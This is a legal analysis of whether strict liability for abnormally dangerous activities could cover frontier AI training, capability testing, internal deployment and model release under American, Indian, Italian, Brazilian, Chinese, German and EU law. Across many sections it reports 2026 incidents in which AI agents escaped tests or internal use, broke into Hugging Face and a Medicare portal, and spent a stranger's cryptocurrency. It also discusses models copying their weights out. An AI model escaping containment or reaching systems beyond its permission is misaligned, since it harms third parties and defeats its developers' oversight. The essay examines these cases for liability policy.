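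The Oregon judges suggested that a person who fires a gun might be strictly liable, but an Illinois court refused to impose strict liability in *Miller v. Civil Constructors* (1995), which Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability* reprints. A bullet had ricocheted during target practice in a gravel pit and caused a man to fall from a truck. The court held that he had to prove negligence, although it expects a very high degree of care from anyone holding a gun. So a victim of gunfire may be unable to hold anyone strictly liable.

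Critics object that courts measure the danger of selling guns by assuming that everyone behaves reasonably. That assumption will always make gun sales look safe, although sellers know that some buyers will commit crimes. The objection is strong, but it would be hard to limit to guns, since some car buyers will drive drunk. A court that accepted it would have to decide which products are dangerous enough, and the judges in these cases did not want to do that.

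Congress has largely settled the matter for guns. A 2005 statute bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over criminal misuse of their products, with six exceptions, according to *federal law on immunity statutes*, a guide from the gun-control group Giffords. One exception covers a seller who negligently supplies a gun to a buyer likely to misuse it. The statute protects only the firearms industry, so other sellers have to rely on the judges' rule.

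That rule does not protect someone who keeps a dangerous thing and loses control of it. In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings across a wide area. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable, even though the thieves had caused the explosion deliberately. The court reasoned that thieves destroying a building to cover their tracks is not so rare that a company storing explosives can treat it as a freak event.

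## Which AI activities would meet the American test?

American courts could most plausibly apply the label "abnormally dangerous" to testing frontier AI models for dangerous abilities and to using the most capable unreleased models inside the company. The label fits selling access to a model or publishing its weights much less well. Even for testing and internal use, victims would struggle to show the physical harm that the Third Restatement requires, because the agents that misbehaved in 2026 mostly read or copied data. No American court appears to have ruled on the question.

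### Who argues for the label

Renee Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applied all six factors of the Second Restatement to an AI tool that health-care providers use to pick patients for extra care. The tool favoured white patients over Black patients, and Henson concluded that using it may be abnormally dangerous. Her general reason is that the creators of AI systems don't know precisely how their systems reach their results, so victims would find it hard to prove what a careful developer should have foreseen. She wants strict liability for AI only for injury to people, land or belongings where the use of the tool is itself abnormally dangerous.

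The health tool is an awkward example because it is not a frontier model and, by Henson's own account, is widely used. The best-known tool of this kind was also biased largely because its designers had it predict patients' costs instead of how ill they were, which they could change. Henson partly deals with the problem by proposing to drop two of the six factors, common usage and the suitability of the place. But that would be a new test, which a court bound by the old one could not adopt.

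Her comparison with nuclear energy is more useful. She cites a 2008 case in which a federal appeals court held that companies that had made plutonium for the government at Hanford in the 1940s had carried on an abnormally dangerous activity. So courts will sometimes apply the doctrine to an entirely new technology. But the Hanford claims were about radiation making the neighbours ill, which is the kind of injury the doctrine has always covered.

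Gabriel Weil limits his argument to the most advanced systems. In a paper that he quotes on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says that training and deploying them is clearly not in common usage, because it takes so much computing power. He thinks a highly significant risk may remain even when developers are careful, but expects that point to be controversial. He also concedes that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation", and that courts would probably not do so by applying existing doctrine mechanically.

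Weil objected when another writer took this to mean that he thought the label "super unlikely" to fit. He argues that courts should extend the category if they become convinced that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that doing so would be consistent with the reasons the category exists. He is fairly pessimistic, however, about whether they will.

Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, relies on developers' own statements that their models are quickly getting better at breaking into computers and that the safeguards are imperfect, because the systems accept any text as input and don't always respond in the same way. He concludes that advanced AI creates "some degree of risk" to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could each be liable for all of the harm. He admits that the case "isn't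 a slam-dunk".

### Does enough danger remain when the developer is careful?

Porcaro's premise is true but too weak to meet the test, because some risk remains in almost every activity, as Judge Posner pointed out in the leaking tank car case, and the Third Restatement requires a *highly significant* risk. A victim would need evidence of how often containment fails when the developer has taken reasonable care, and no developer appears to have published such a figure. The accidents of 2026 don't provide one either, because in some of them the testers had not cut off internet access.

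The size of the possible harm helps the victim more. According to the Third Restatement's commentary, a risk can be highly significant because harm is unusually likely or because it could be enormous. Developers have said a good deal about the second possibility. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which four nonprofits seek to freeze frontier development, cites Anthropic's filing for its planned sale of shares, where the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A judge might still want to know whether the chance of such an incident is one in ten or one in a million, and experts disagree enormously about that.

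Henson's point about unpredictability could also help developers, because the Third Restatement covers only *foreseeable* risks. A developer could agree that nobody can predict what its models will do, and argue that the harm was therefore unforeseeable. This defence would probably fail after a hacking test, since anyone who tells an agent to hack can foresee a break-in. It would be stronger if a model did something of a kind nobody had seen before.

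The Third Restatement test assumes that everyone takes care. Malicious users do not, so a court applying it would leave out most of the danger they pose. Weil says that care may not be enough to prevent harm from either misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or misuse, but on this reading only misalignment would count.

Scholars also disagree about what "reasonable care" includes. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript of July 2026, Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a negligence claim would fail because no precaution was missing. Ramakrishnan, who describes the manuscript, disagrees because releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a company breaches its duty if it sells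 a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites Lord Reid's remark, in a House of Lords case, that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without substantial risk to others, they should not play there at all. The cricket club won that case because the risk was small. Ramakrishnan has found no AI developer that defended itself by saying its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent, and he notes that developers instead say they took reasonable precautions.

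If Ramakrishnan is right, victims could win more negligence cases, but the argument for strict liability would be weaker, because a careful developer would hold back the most dangerous models and less danger would remain. His examples concern a particular drug and a particular cricket ground, so they best support his view when applied to the release of a particular model. It is much harder to imagine a judge letting a jury decide that building frontier models at all is careless, and on that question Weil seems closer to how courts behave.

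### Is frontier AI development in common usage?

Only a few companies train frontier models, but more than a billion people use AI. Under the Third Restatement, an activity in common usage cannot be abnormally dangerous, so the result may depend on whether the judge defines the activity as training frontier models or as using AI.

Developers would probably cite the Third Restatement's commentary on electricity. It treats transmitting electricity as a common activity because the wires reach almost every home, even though usually only one company transmits it in a given place. Developers could argue that AI is similar, since a few companies supply it and nearly everyone is connected.

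The comparison works better for a chatbot that the public uses every day than for what happens before a model is released. Most homes use electricity, some of it from nuclear reactors, but it would be odd to say that running a reactor is therefore in common usage. Testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off is more like running a reactor than using electricity. The majority in the Washington fireworks case reasoned similarly when it counted the people who set off displays and ignored the many who watch.

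Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread as more companies, including foreign ones, learn to build capable models. He thinks developing such models will then be harder to call uncommon. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that open models from China would match the newest hacking abilities of his company's models within a year and a half.

This objection is weaker than it looks when applied to developing models. Even if a hundred companies did so, they would be a tiny part of the population, as blasting firms are, and people outside the industry would still bear a risk they did not create. The objection is stronger when applied to running a capable agent. If every accountant and plumber has an agent that can break into a badly protected network, running one will be about as common as driving. If Ramakrishnan's forecast is right, courts might therefore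 rule out strict liability for users long before they rule it out for developers.

By definition, only the leading companies are at the frontier, so "frontier development" can never become common, however many companies build dangerous models. A judge might reasonably distrust a label that guarantees this result. The label would also exempt a company that built an equally dangerous model two years later. Defining the activity by what the model can do would avoid both problems, but someone would then have to decide which abilities count.

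### Where does a dangerous capability begin?

Ramakrishnan accepts that some AI abilities, such as designing a new pathogen without human help, look abnormally dangerous. Others do not, such as sending a lot of e-mail efficiently, even though a criminal could use that ability to spread malicious software. He finds the abilities in between harder to classify. Suppose one model can carry out a long attack on a power company by itself, another can find flaws in sophisticated code, and a third can find flaws only in simple code. A judge could not tell from the nature of these abilities which ones to class as abnormally dangerous. They differ only in how much risk each creates and how good the reason for releasing it must be, which a court already considers in a negligence case.

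He adds that the same ability can protect people. A model that finds software flaws helps owners repair them as well as helping criminals exploit them, and publishing such a model might do more good than harm once attackers have similar tools.

The first of these points would trouble judges, but it is not decisive. The law often draws lines through matters of degree. Hauling a tanker of petrol is abnormally dangerous in Washington, while driving with a full tank is not, and nobody can say exactly how many gallons make the difference. Legislatures have started to draw such lines for AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Ramakrishnan cites, counts a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk. New York has a similar law. Judges could borrow these definitions, but legislators wrote them to decide what developers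 must disclose, and a small error matters less there than in a claim for billions of dollars.

The line is easier to draw when the developer has already identified the dangerous ability. A company does this when it switches off its cyber filters to test how well a model can hack, so a court would not need a general theory to see which danger was involved.

### No sale and no outside criminal

Ramakrishnan's most serious doctrinal objection is the courts' exception for sellers of dangerous things, which protected the gun companies in the Oregon belt-buckle case. Weil partly answers this in *Your AI Breaks It?* by arguing that AI developers can build in safeguards against misuse, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for defending a home but not for murder. He is right that this separates AI from guns, but it also weakens his larger argument, because it suggests that care can reduce the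 danger, which is a reason to stay with negligence.

A better reply is that much of frontier AI development involves no sale. When a developer tests a model or uses it on its own systems, the model stays in the developer's hands and no customer decides how to use it. As with blasting, harm can occur without a criminal or anyone else outside the developer causing it. This happened in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan does not really dispute this argument. He stresses that developers create serious risks during development and internal use, and that any good liability rules must cover them, though he would do it through negligence.

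The sellers' exception is therefore a strong objection to strict liability for releasing models but a weak one to strict liability for keeping them. Van der Merwe and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2024, noting that strict liability usually ends once a dangerous object leaves its maker's control. They thought frontier AI could "conceivably" qualify if systems became able to carry out cyberattacks by themselves, which has since happened, but warned that judges are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

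### The activities one by one

Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI, and different kinds of harm from it, call for different rules, including negligence, products liability and strict liability. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) likewise criticises proposals to make AI companies strictly liable across the board. Neither argument rules out strict liability for particular activities. The table gives a rough estimate of how these activities would do under the Third Restatement.

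| Activity | Does serious danger remain despite care? | Is it uncommon? | Can it harm strangers without a buyer or criminal? | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Doubtful, since developers can cut it off from live systems | Yes, at the frontier | Yes | Weak |
| Testing dangerous capabilities | Arguable; depends on whether full isolation is practical | Yes | Yes | Fair |
| Storing weights | Probably not, unless models can copy themselves out | Yes | Rarely | Weak |
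| Internal deployment | Arguable, since agents need access to real systems | Yes, for unreleased frontier models | Yes | Fair |
| Access through the company's servers | Mostly misuse, which the test leaves out | Disputed | Sometimes | Poor |
| Open-weight release | Mostly misuse | Few publish, many use | Sometimes, once someone runs the model | Very poor |

Of the AI activities that can cause harm without an outside wrongdoer, training has the weakest claim to being abnormally dangerous. An agent in training can reach other people's systems, as OpenAI's did in May, but the company has since blocked live internet access during training, which suggests that the danger was avoidable. Developers also choose the tasks they train on. Ramakrishnan quotes a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said it was not using very long or real-world tasks that might teach a model to seek power. If a model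 acts months later on bad habits from its training, the victim could sue over the later activity without having to show that training is abnormally dangerous.

Whether capability testing qualifies depends on how well it can be isolated. If a developer could learn the same things from computers with no connection to the outside world, reasonable care would remove most of the danger and the claim should fail. The claim would be much stronger if testing needs realistic networks, or if agents keep finding unknown flaws in software that careful engineers had checked. The victim could point out that OpenAI, Anthropic's contractor and the British government all let agents reach real targets within a few months, though at least two of those accidents involved avoidable choices about internet access.

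The Second Restatement would add two factors. The suitability of the place matters little on the internet, where every target is equally near, but a judge might say that a network with any route to the internet is the wrong place to practise hacking. The value of the activity would favour the developer, because companies use tests like these to find out whether a model is dangerous. Strict liability would produce a strange result if it covered the test but not the release. A company that tested its model and had an accident would be liable regardless of fault, while a company that skipped the test would be liable only if a court found the omission careless.

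The Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about sonic booms from military aircraft, that people may sue the federal government for negligence but not under strict liability. An American agency that repeated the British experiment could therefore avoid a strict liability claim that a private company might face for the same harm.

Internal deployment may eventually become the AI activity most likely to meet the test. Developers use their own models mainly to speed up and automate AI research, and Ramakrishnan notes that many of them aim to automate it entirely. He thinks they might also have models trade on financial markets. None of this can be done in isolation from the outside world. A developer can approve every consequential step by hand, but that defeats much of the purpose of automation, so the risk that remains after reasonable care is likely to be higher than when testing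 a model. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was an internal model with an ordinary research task.

The developer would answer that monitoring catches most misbehaviour and that thousands of ordinary businesses also run agents. The second point is only partly right, because other businesses run released models with the usual protections, whereas a developer may run a stronger model without them. But if the public versions follow a few weeks later, the difference becomes small, and a judge might see internal use as an early stage of a common practice.

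Storing model weights differs from storing explosives because explosives can go off by accident, while weights do nothing until someone runs them. The Anchorage case, in which Alaska's highest court made the companies responsible for an explosives store pay even though thieves had set off the blast, may therefore be a less close precedent than *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), which Ramakrishnan cites. In *Bridges*, North Carolina's highest court held that merely possessing a legal but dangerous object does not make its owner automatically liable when somebody else takes it and commits a crime. The position would change if models could reliably copy themselves to outside computers, because the danger would then come from the stored weights themselves.

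When customers reach a model through the developer's servers, the sellers' exception fits only loosely. The weights never leave the company, which can watch what the model does and switch it off. In that respect the developer is more like a firm that sets off blasts where its customers ask than a shop that sells dynamite. But the customer usually chooses the task, and the comparison with electricity is strongest here because there are so many customers. The Third Restatement also denies strict liability to people who were hurt because they came into contact with an activity to get some benefit from it. That would exclude most customers, leaving the rule to strangers harmed by the service.

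Almost everything weighs against open-weight release meeting the test. The developer hands over the model, often for free, and other people decide how to use it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly retrains a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. He doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable without evidence that it had reason to distrust the university. That is surely right for a diagnostic tool, but less obvious for a model whose developer knew that users could easily unlock its ability to design pathogens. A court that wanted to hold that developer liable would probably find that publishing the weights was careless.

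### When the harm is only financial or digital

The doctrine covers physical harm, so a court could call an activity abnormally dangerous and still award most of the victims of 2026 nothing. Hugging Face's main losses were copied data, replaced credentials and the cost of investigators. The small railway in the tank-car case also sued for the cost of a cleanup, but there a toxic liquid had spilled in its yard.

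Courts have not settled whether damage to data counts as physical, and the nearest guidance comes from insurance disputes. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal judge in Arizona held that computers which had lost their programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage. Three years later, in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury*, a federal appeals court held that damage to software and data was not damage to tangible property. Those judges were interpreting insurance contracts, so a court applying the Restatement could go either way. Under the first decision, a company would have a reasonable argument if an AI agent wiped its servers, but not if the agent only copied files.

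Stolen money is also a difficult case. Ramakrishnan imagines a beginner who learns coding from a model and then robs a bank's customer, and notes that the economic-loss rule, which restricts claims for money lost without injury or property damage, might complicate recovery. The agent that spent a stranger's cryptocurrency would raise the same problem, even though no human stole the money.

Porcaro recognises that courts have traditionally looked for injuries and property damage, but he thinks the doctrine could stretch, particularly where a cyberattack has physical effects. Such cases would need little stretching. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's systems and a patient died, the death would be the kind of harm the rule covers, and it should not matter that the cause was digital.

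Changes elsewhere in the law would probably help other victims more. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend negligence to financial and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. He also wants them to let juries infer carelessness from such behaviour, so that victims need not work out what mistake the developer made. In a piece quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Weil wrote that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an agent "very differently, at least for now". A court that treated agents like employees could hold a developer liable for the break-in even if the company had supervised its agents well, without deciding whether AI is abnormally dangerous.

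### Nobody has tried it in court

Porcaro predicted in July that someone would soon make the argument in court, perhaps over a data breach or a scam. By early December 2026, no complaint or ruling against an AI company appeared to rely on the doctrine. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, said that his company would not take legal action. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect suits over runaway agents to depend on negligence and on whether the developer could foresee the harm. They say that victims might also use laws against unauthorised access to computers.

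Most of the lawsuits filed against AI companies this year concern people who used a chatbot or whom a user harmed. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a wrongful-death suit, claims strict product liability, negligence and unfair competition. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) follows much the same pattern. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) adds negligent entrustment, a claim used against people who lend cars to dangerous drivers. Despite its similar name, strict product liability differs from strict liability for dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, because the claimant has to show that the product was defective.

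Florida's suit against OpenAI is harder to classify. The state's attorney general filed ten claims in June, and the National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) lists "strict liability" among them without specifying which kind. The suit accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT while hiding its risks, so the term more likely refers to product liability.

The nonprofits' November suit comes closest in spirit. Their complaint alleges that developers have no reliable way to control their systems, which is nearly what a court would have to find to call the work abnormally dangerous. But they are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law to stop the work. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint names five practices as unlawful, including self-improving AI and the development of superintelligence.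 The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities would be of little use in stopping these practices, because it makes people pay for accidents without making their work unlawful.

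## How do other countries' rules on dangerous activities treat AI?

English courts ask whether a dangerous thing escaped from land, and most American courts ask whether the activity is uncommon. Some other countries have a general rule on dangerous activities, in a civil code or a ruling of their highest court, that sets neither condition. As written, several of these rules fit frontier AI better than the English rule in Rylands v Fletcher does. But no court appears to have applied one to a frontier developer, and the European Union considered but did not adopt strict liability for high-risk AI.

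### India: liability without defences

On 4 and 6 December 1985, a year after the gas disaster at Bhopal, oleum gas escaped from a Shriram chemical plant in Delhi. A lawyer, M.C. Mehta, had already asked the Supreme Court to close the company's works because they endangered people nearby. Three judges let Shriram reopen the works on conditions. Five judges then considered what such a company owes when an accident kills or injures people.

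India's Supreme Court set a stricter rule in *M.C. Mehta and Anr. vs. Union of India & Ors* (1986, often cited as 1987). Chief Justice Bhagwati thought the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, from the 1860s, could not guide a modern industrial economy. He held that an enterprise in a "hazardous or inherently dangerous" industry must compensate everyone its accidents harm, however careful it was. It cannot use any of the defences that *Rylands* allows, such as an act of God or the act of a stranger. The rule protects workers in the factory as well as neighbours, so nothing has to escape from the site.

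Bhagwati reasoned that victims cannot work out which part of a complicated process failed, while the company has the resources to find and guard against dangers. He also reasoned that a company may run a dangerous business for profit only on condition that it absorbs the cost of accidents as an overhead. These arguments apply fairly well to AI developers. Bhagwati accepted that a developing economy needs hazardous industries, so the judgment did not threaten the trade itself.

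Most unusually, Bhagwati held that compensation must grow with the size and wealth of the enterprise, so that it deters. A frontier developer could therefore owe far more than a start-up for the same accident. The court gave no formula, and one objection is that a small, badly run plant may be more dangerous than a large one. Later judges have not applied this rule consistently. In 2024 the Supreme Court set aside an environmental penalty that a tribunal had based on a company's turnover, reasoning that revenue had no connection with the damage.

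The five judges awarded no compensation and told a legal aid board to bring the victims' claims in other courts. Some judges later treated the new rule as not binding because the case had not required it. The Supreme Court of India (1996) removed most of that doubt when it applied absolute liability to chemical factories in Rajasthan whose waste had polluted wells. *M.P. Electricity Board v. Shail Kumari* (2002) concerned a cyclist killed by a live wire on a flooded road. The electricity board blamed a man who had been stealing electricity, but the court still held the board liable. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model weights had been stolen could not escape liability simply by blaming the thief.

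An Indian court would have to extend the rule to cover AI. Bhagwati wrote about threats to the health and safety of people in the factory and the surrounding area, but an escaped AI agent could harm someone on another continent. He also wrote that "Law cannot afford to remain static", so a judge who wanted to extend the rule would have some support. The type of harm is probably the bigger obstacle, as it is in England and the United States, because copying a company's data does not threaten anyone's health or safety.

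Few Indian lawyers have argued that absolute liability could apply to AI developers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Tort Liability*, the law student Soni argues that courts could impose it on the developer of an unaudited self-driving vehicle or diagnostic tool. These are weak examples because neither is much like a chemical plant. Tests of frontier models' hacking abilities would suit the argument better.

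Bharti and Kaur (2026), in *Enterprise Liability and Risk Governance in the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar result with a different argument. They want firms that profit from AI to bear the cost of its accidents, and they rely largely on American cases about hospitals and drug makers. The main objections they report are that nobody can say exactly which firms belong to the "enterprise" and that firms sharing a loss may each take less care.

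Most practical proposals in India concern other kinds of liability. Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka (2026), in *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime*, note that India has no AI statute. They propose that each company's responsibility depend on its control over a system, and that courts be able to presume causation and order developers to disclose evidence. Their report covers statutes but not tort doctrines, so it does not address whether *Mehta* already gives victims a stronger claim.

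An Indian court could also treat an AI agent like an employee, but employers are liable only for wrongs committed in the course of the job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court held that a bank was not liable for an employee's fraud because it fell outside that limit. For an AI agent, the equivalent question would be whether it acted within the scope its operator had configured. This test would give developers a defence in the cases where an agent goes furthest beyond its instructions, whereas absolute liability would not.

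### Italy: proving that you took every suitable measure

Article 2050 of Italy's Civil Code covers anyone who harms another person while carrying on an activity that is dangerous by its nature or because of the means used. They must compensate the victim unless they prove they took all suitable measures to avoid the harm. The victim only has to show that the activity was dangerous and caused the harm.

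According to Salanitro (2025), most Italian scholars read this rule as strict liability, a growing minority read it as a demanding form of fault liability, and the courts have not settled the matter. If a model escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about, its developer would probably have to point to a cause outside its control under strict liability. Under the fault reading, it might avoid liability by showing that its containment was as good as anyone could build. OpenAI would have struggled to avoid liability for the July breach of Hugging Face on either reading, given the earlier escapes.

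The article has no fixed list of activities, so judges decide what counts as dangerous. They have included explosives and gas cylinders, and in 2009 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, added making and selling cigarettes. American courts generally refuse to apply strict liability for dangerous activities to sellers. Italy might therefore be a better place than the United States to bring a claim over open-weight release.

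Italian legislators have also applied Article 2050 to harm done with information. From 2004 to 2018 the privacy code made anyone who processed personal data liable under it, including for non-financial harm. In 2016 the Court of Cassation relied on this rule in a case about an unauthorised transfer from an online postal account, and held that the post office had to prove its security was adequate. The ruling is a closer precedent for a computer break-in than anything in the Rylands cases, though it rested on a special statutory provision that Italy has since repealed.

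The jurist Ruffolo connects Article 2050 with high-risk AI and sees it as adding to other kinds of liability rather than replacing them. Other Italian scholars have considered applying it to autonomous software agents and to medical devices that injure patients despite meeting every safety rule. Their work mostly concerns AI in use, but Article 2050's wording applies at least as easily to testing a model's hacking ability.

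In April 2025, Italy had no specific rules on civil liability for AI, according to a national report published by the Association Henri Capitant (2025). An AI law passed that September required the government to write some, including rules on who must prove what. Peru borrowed Italy's approach to dangerous activities for its own civil code, as described in *Responsabilità da esercizio di attività pericolose* (Riccio, 2025).

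### Brazil and China

Brazil's Article 927 is broader still. When an activity that someone normally carries on involves, by its nature, a risk to the rights of others, it requires compensation even if the defendant proves it took care. "Rights" covers more than health and property, so someone whose data was copied could try to use the rule. In 2020 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court confirmed that it can apply to accidents at work, in a case about an armoured-car guard who suffered psychological harm after a robbery. The employer was liable even though criminals had caused the danger.

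The weakness of such a broad rule is that almost every business creates some risk to others, so judges have to decide how much risk is enough for the rule to apply, as American judges do.

A Brazilian bill introduced in 2023 would have made suppliers and operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, and presumed those of other AI systems to be at fault. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 dropped these rules and left liability to existing law, with judges required to consider how autonomous and risky the system was. If that version became law, Article 927 of the Civil Code would probably be the main basis for strict liability outside consumer cases.

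China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, has a chapter on "ultrahazardous" activities. Article 1236 sets the general rule that anyone who harms others through such an activity is liable. The following articles deal with particular activities, each with its own defences. The operator of a nuclear plant can escape liability by proving that the harm resulted from war or that the victim caused it deliberately. People who keep explosives, poisons or dangerous germs, or who run high-voltage lines or high-speed trains, can also rely on *force majeure*, an event that nobody could have foreseen, avoided or overcome.

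AI is not on the list, so a victim would have to rely on the general article, and Chinese scholars disagree about whether courts can use it alone. Early signs suggest that courts will apply ordinary fault rules to chatbots. In a ruling reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim by a man whom a chatbot had misinformed about a university campus. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, and required proof of fault. The ruling is weak evidence of how courts would treat a hacking test, which is much more dangerous than a wrong answer about a campus.

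One article in the chapter would fit the theft of model weights if a court classed the weights as ultrahazardous. If a thief takes an ultrahazardous thing and harms someone with it, the owner shares the liability unless it proves that it took a high degree of care to prevent the theft. In England or the United States, the victim would probably have to prove that the owner's security was poor.

### Germany: strict liability only by statute

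German courts will not extend strict liability to a new danger by analogy. In 1908 a storm tore a Zeppelin airship from its moorings near Stuttgart, injuring a spectator. He argued that airships were at least as dangerous as trains, whose operators were already strictly liable by statute. In 1912 the Imperial Court refused to extend the railway statute, and legislators created strict liability for aircraft only in 1922. In 1971 the Federal Court of Justice likewise refused to extend strict liability to a burst water main, and parliament later changed the law to cover water pipes.

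German judges would almost certainly refuse to treat frontier AI as a dangerous activity without a statute, because German law relies on specific provisions for strict liability, such as those for animals and motor vehicles. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes this approach as common in civil-law countries. It adds that countries reluctant to impose strict liability, such as England, may stretch the duty of care until liability is almost inevitable. German judges could do something similar in negligence cases, so a careless developer might still be liable, though one that had taken every reasonable precaution would not be.

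### The European Union's retreat from strict liability

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Under Parliament's own draft, these operators could avoid liability only in cases of *force majeure* and had to carry insurance. Operators included both the companies that used a system and those that provided its backend support, and a victim could claim the full amount from any of them. For other AI systems, the draft presumed the operator was at fault unless it proved that it had taken proper care.

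The draft capped compensation at €2 million for deaths and injuries, and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. If a single accident killed many people, their families would have shared the €2 million. Under India's rule, by contrast, larger companies pay more.

The European Commission chose a milder approach. It first proposed the AI Act, which aims to prevent accidents. Its draft AI Liability Directive of September 2022 still required fault but would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. According to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, judges could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed a causal link between the fault and the harm.

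The European Parliament's research service suggested in 2024 that the proposed AI Liability Directive should also cover general-purpose AI, which would have included frontier models. But governments did not agree on a text, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal. Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary that May, although Axel Voss, the member leading Parliament's work on it, wanted to continue. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

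A few months earlier, a study for Parliament, Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), had again recommended strict liability. It proposed making a single operator responsible for each high-risk system, so that victims would not have to find out which of several companies had caused the harm. The operator could insure itself and recover some of the cost from the others. Bertolini thought that passing the 2022 draft unchanged would be worse than withdrawing it, because it would give victims little help and make better legislation harder to pass later. He seems right that the draft's presumption was of limited use, since the victim would still have had to establish the developer's fault.

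The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, but not that the company was careless. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or the product obviously malfunctioned. The UK Human Rights Blog calls this "qualified strict liability", because deciding whether a product is defective involves some of the same questions as deciding negligence.

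The directive also keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers would probably use it whenever a model did something new. The defence is weaker for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer must also take account of what scientists learn after the release.

Like Britain's 1987 Act, the directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it does not compensate businesses and because OpenAI had not put its research model on the market. The directive would be more useful to a person whose AI assistant deleted their family photographs, since it covers the destruction of personal data. It excludes free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a model is probably exempt, but a company that publishes one to attract customers may not be.

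Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reads the new directive and the abandoned one as signs of a shift towards stricter liability. That is fair compared with the old product rules, which did not clearly cover software, but the EU has moved away from stricter liability compared with what Parliament requested in 2020.

Accidents outside the directive fall under national law, usually that of the country where the damage occurs. Suppose an agent escaped from a developer's test and shut down machinery at two factories, one in Milan and one in Munich. The owner in Milan could use Article 2050 to make the developer prove that it took adequate precautions. The owner in Munich would normally have to prove that the developer was at fault.

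## Would strict liability make AI development safer than negligence does?

Strict liability would probably make developers more careful about accidents they could afford to pay for. When an accident would bankrupt the developer, a negligence rule can lead to more care, but only if victims can usually prove what the developer did wrong. For the worst catastrophes, neither rule gives a developer nearly enough reason to be careful. This reasoning about incentives doesn't depend on whether a court could fit AI into an existing legal category.

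### How much of a risky activity is too much?

In American law, a careful driver who hits a pedestrian usually owes nothing. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that a negligence rule therefore gives people a reason to drive carefully but no reason to drive less.

*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) gives an example in which driving carefully on a certain trip costs the driver $50 in time and effort, and the trip still causes $70 of expected harm (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability). Society gains from the trip only if it is worth more than $120 to the driver. Under negligence, a careful driver bears only the $50, so will take a trip worth $60. Under strict liability, the driver also bears the $70 and stays at home.

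Shavell sees another advantage in strict liability. A court can check whether a construction firm put up a safety barrier, but it will struggle to judge whether the firm should have replaced an ageing crane or trained its staff better. A firm that pays for every accident has to weigh those precautions itself, and the court only needs to know how much harm the accident did.

In a negligence case over the July breach of Hugging Face, a court would have asked whether OpenAI's containment was reasonable. It would probably not have asked whether the test needed so many agents, although more agents meant more chances of an escape. It also could not easily have judged whether better-designed training tasks would have produced a less reckless model. A strictly liable developer would have a financial reason to consider both questions before the test.

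Weil relies heavily on the argument about activity levels. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless, which narrows the gap between negligence and strict liability for a single big decision. This reply does little to address how much of an activity someone carries out, and Ramakrishnan accepts that few judges would let a jury find a lorry driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route. A claim that a developer ran too many tests would probably fail too.

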